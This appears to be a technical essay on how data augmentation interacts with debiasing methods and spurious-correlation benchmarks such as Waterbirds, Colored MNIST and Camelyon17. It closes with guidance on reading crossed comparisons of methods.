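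The result for generic augmentation assumes unlimited images from each domain. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples. The theory also assumes that test domains come from the same population as training domains. Under this assumption, misleading features are uninformative on average at test time, whereas Colored MNIST reverses the cue in its test set.

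The largest practical gain came on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in patches of microscope slides. The three training hospitals' slides differ in stain colour, which happens to correlate with the label. Gao and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the two dyes without changing the cells' shapes. Standard training with this transform scored 90.5% on slides from an unseen hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. The alternatives included generic augmentations, IRM and several other methods meant to make models ignore the domain.

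That is a strong result for the transform, but the main comparison doesn't combine it with IRM or the other methods, so it can't show whether they would add anything. The gain also depends on the starting model. With CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images, the stain transform raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

Augmentation can also work when the training set has no examples that break the spurious correlation, which many debiasing methods need. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed every Waterbirds training image in which the background contradicted the label. Their method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to locate the bird, fills in the background where the bird was, and pastes birds onto backgrounds from other images. It reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy because swapping creates the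 combinations that the training set lacks. Standard training reached 33.4%, Group DRO 27.6% and DFR 15.1%.

### Augmentation as knowledge of the cue

Roder and Schweighofer could build AutoBackSwap only because they knew the cue was the background. They also tried a heavy generic pipeline of MixUp, CutMix and colour jitter, which lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% on the same reduced training set and from 89.1% to 31.6% on the easiest version of Spawrious, the dog-picture benchmark. More augmentation was clearly not enough, and the successful pipeline differed in that it targeted the background.

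Researchers already separate debiasing methods by the knowledge they require. In the results table of *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) mark whether each method needs to know the type of bias in advance. One that does is ReBias, which assumes the cue is something like colour or texture. Their own method assumes only that the cue is easier to learn than the core feature.

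The scores below are for training sets in which 0.5% of the images contradict the cue. This version of Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours.

| Method | Needs the type of bias | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| ReBias | Yes | 70.5% | 22.3% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | No | 65.2% | 30.0% |

ReBias doubled the accuracy of standard training on Colored MNIST, where its assumption fits, but gained nothing on Corrupted CIFAR-10. A ranking on Colored MNIST alone would put it first without showing how much it depends on that assumption. The same applies to a pipeline with greyscale conversion. *BiaSwap* (2021) lists an augmentation that changes images' style among the approaches that define the type of bias in advance, and warns that such approaches may not work on other types.

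Some augmentations don't require knowledge of the cue. Lee and colleagues' method trains one encoder for the cue and another for the core feature, then augments the data by swapping cue features between images. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) also addresses cases where nobody has identified the bias, but cautions that methods can fail when they rely on an inaccurate estimate of it. These augmentations belong with the methods that receive no information about the cue.

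The objection can go too far, because almost every pipeline contains some prior knowledge. Mirroring assumes that left and right don't matter. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that even their procedure for selecting transforms with domain labels starts from a list that someone chose. It is more useful to distinguish general knowledge of the task from knowledge of the correlation that the test set breaks. Stain jitter is close to the border between the two. Anyone who works with slides from several hospitals could know that stains vary without looking at this benchmark's labels.

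A fair ranking would give competing methods comparable information and report how much annotation it required. AutoBackSwap needed 287 Waterbirds images with the bird marked patch by patch, while Group DRO needs a background label for all 4,795 training images. On the full training set, AutoBackSwap beat DFR's 90.7% by more than two points. A team that can obtain the patch labels might reasonably prefer AutoBackSwap, but the result doesn't show that augmentation in general makes DFR unnecessary.

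### Augmentation as a change to the benchmark

If standard training no longer fails, a benchmark has little left to say about how well other methods prevent the failure. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, make this one of three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others.
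- **Discriminative power:** different methods must get different worst-group scores.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark must agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and less with others.

Bell and colleagues proposed these requirements after finding that methods rank differently on different popular benchmarks. In published scores, methods' results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, and negatively with those on NICO++, a collection of everyday objects, plants and animals in varied settings. DFR ranked first on Waterbirds and second-last on NICO++. Some of these differences may be noise, since a different method came first on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own runs.

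To judge whether two benchmarks pose a similar problem, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

X and Y are the images and labels in the worst test group. M_ERM is a network with standard training, and M_RW is the same network trained with more weight on images from small groups. A high K means that discouraging reliance on the cue makes the correct labels much more probable. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. (The values look like averages per image. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, 1.32 means that the reweighted network gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability.)

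The evidence that K identifies similar benchmarks is suggestive. For each of eight datasets, Bell and colleagues chose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of the datasets, the chosen method did at least as well as the methods with the best averages across benchmarks, but several of the differences were under one point.

#### What this implies for pipelines

Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric, without including the augmentation pipeline. Their first requirement suggests, though they do not say so, that the same dataset can be a valid benchmark with one pipeline and an invalid one with another, because whether standard training fails can depend on the pipeline. Colored MNIST is the clearest case, since standard training fails on the coloured digits but comes close to the best possible score on greyscale ones. If the pipeline converts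 the images to greyscale, a ranking of debiasing methods would mostly reflect chance and small differences in how well the methods read digits. The dataset is still useful with a pipeline that preserves the colour cue.

Two of their observations support this. In a footnote, they point out that a greyscale-only model can't exploit the colours in Colored MNIST, even though colour and label remain correlated in the data. They also found that replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with solid grey lowered K.

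A team could therefore calculate K separately for each pipeline, but a value near zero is ambiguous because both networks could be doing well on the worst group or both could be doing badly. In the second case, the reweighted network may be memorising the rare images, much as Group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA under ordinary regularisation. The team should therefore report K alongside standard training's worst-group accuracy. It must also judge when standard training has stopped failing, because Bell and colleagues set no numerical threshold.

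A benchmark's group definitions can also hide a failure. ImageNetBG, a version of the ImageNet-9 background benchmark, met none of the three requirements and had a K of −0.01. Yet Huang and colleagues' standard network lost about half its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when objects appeared on another class's background. The version that Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so the methods used class labels instead. ImageNetBG's low K therefore doesn't show that networks ignore the backgrounds.

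One possible response is to build a harder benchmark. Lynch and colleagues created Spawrious partly because they considered earlier benchmarks over-saturated, and they left augmentation that edits the cue for future work. Roder and Schweighofer later tried this kind of augmentation with AutoBackSwap. In one of the harder versions of Spawrious, where pairs of dog breeds exchange backgrounds between training and test, worst-group accuracy was 50.7% with standard training and 78.0% with AutoBackSwap. A transform aimed at the cue can still raise accuracy when the correlation is more complicated, so benchmark designers need to specify which augmentation pipelines are allowed.

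### Three questions about the transform

If the team chose the transform before it knew the spurious cue, the transform is part of ordinary training, and a debiasing method should have to beat it. Crops and flips on Waterbirds usually meet this condition because people use them on almost any photographs, but background swapping does not. A standard transform can also fail the condition if the team tuned its strength on group-labelled validation images. A dated configuration file is better evidence of when and how the team chose the transform than an explanation given later.

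**Would the transform be available if the cue were unknown or impossible to remove?** AutoBackSwap can't separate gender from hair colour in CelebA, and people would think to use it only if they already suspected the background. Ilse and colleagues note that in real applications, one usually can't verify that a transform covers all the features through which the domain affects the image. If the answer is no, the result supports a claim about one cue only. A debiasing method that scores slightly lower might still be more widely useful, but its developers would have to show that on other cues.

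Roder and Schweighofer tested indirectly whether the core feature survives augmentation by changing how they marked the birds. Performance fell sharply when they marked only patches that lay entirely inside the bird, which trims its outline, but marking every patch that contained any part of the bird did little harm. A team should also check accuracy in the groups where the cue agrees with the label, since a pipeline can narrow the gap by lowering accuracy in those groups.

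Even a misleading background can contain useful information. In iWildCam, which consists of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the arrangement of trees is a spurious cue, but the habitat does help to identify the species. Gao and colleagues measured macro F1, a score that gives every species equal weight, on cameras absent from training. Standard training scored 30.2. Pasting animals onto any background raised this to 34.7, and using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species raised it to 36.5. Randomising the habitat therefore scored about two points lower than preserving it. This difference can't appear on Waterbirds, because its test set makes backgrounds uninformative by design.

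These answers suggest treating crops and flips as a stronger baseline, and background swapping as a method that is given knowledge of the cue. Converting Colored MNIST to greyscale is a good remedy for someone who knows that colour is irrelevant, but it relies on that knowledge, and the benchmark can no longer be used to rank debiasing methods. The first point matters for deploying a classifier, the second for comparing methods, and the third for choosing a benchmark.

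### Interpreting a crossed comparison

A crossed comparison narrows the possible conclusions further. In the table below, a "gain" is an improvement over the method's matched baseline that is clearly larger than its standard error. "No gain" means the uncertainty is small enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement. With three seeds, a difference near zero will often meet neither definition.

It also helps to know the highest achievable score, because label noise can leave even an excellent method almost nothing to add.

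| Result | Supported claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain only without cue removal | The method reduces reliance on this cue, and the transform makes it unnecessary on this benchmark | Try a cue that no available transform can remove, and check whether the model has moved to another cue |
| Gain with and without cue removal | The method adds something that this transform doesn't provide | Measure whether any of the cue remains after the transform. If none does, try the method on data without a spurious correlation to see whether it improves training in general |
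| Gain only with augmentation | The combination works, but the method has no demonstrated benefit alone | Replace the transform with one that leaves the cue intact, and check whether the unaugmented model memorised the smallest group |
| No gain, and standard training fails on the worst group | The method doesn't help on this benchmark with these settings | Reproduce a published success with the same code, then check that the core feature is recoverable from the images |
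| No gain, and standard training does well on every group | The benchmark can't show whether the method works with this pipeline | Repeat the comparison with a cue-preserving pipeline, after confirming that standard training fails with it |
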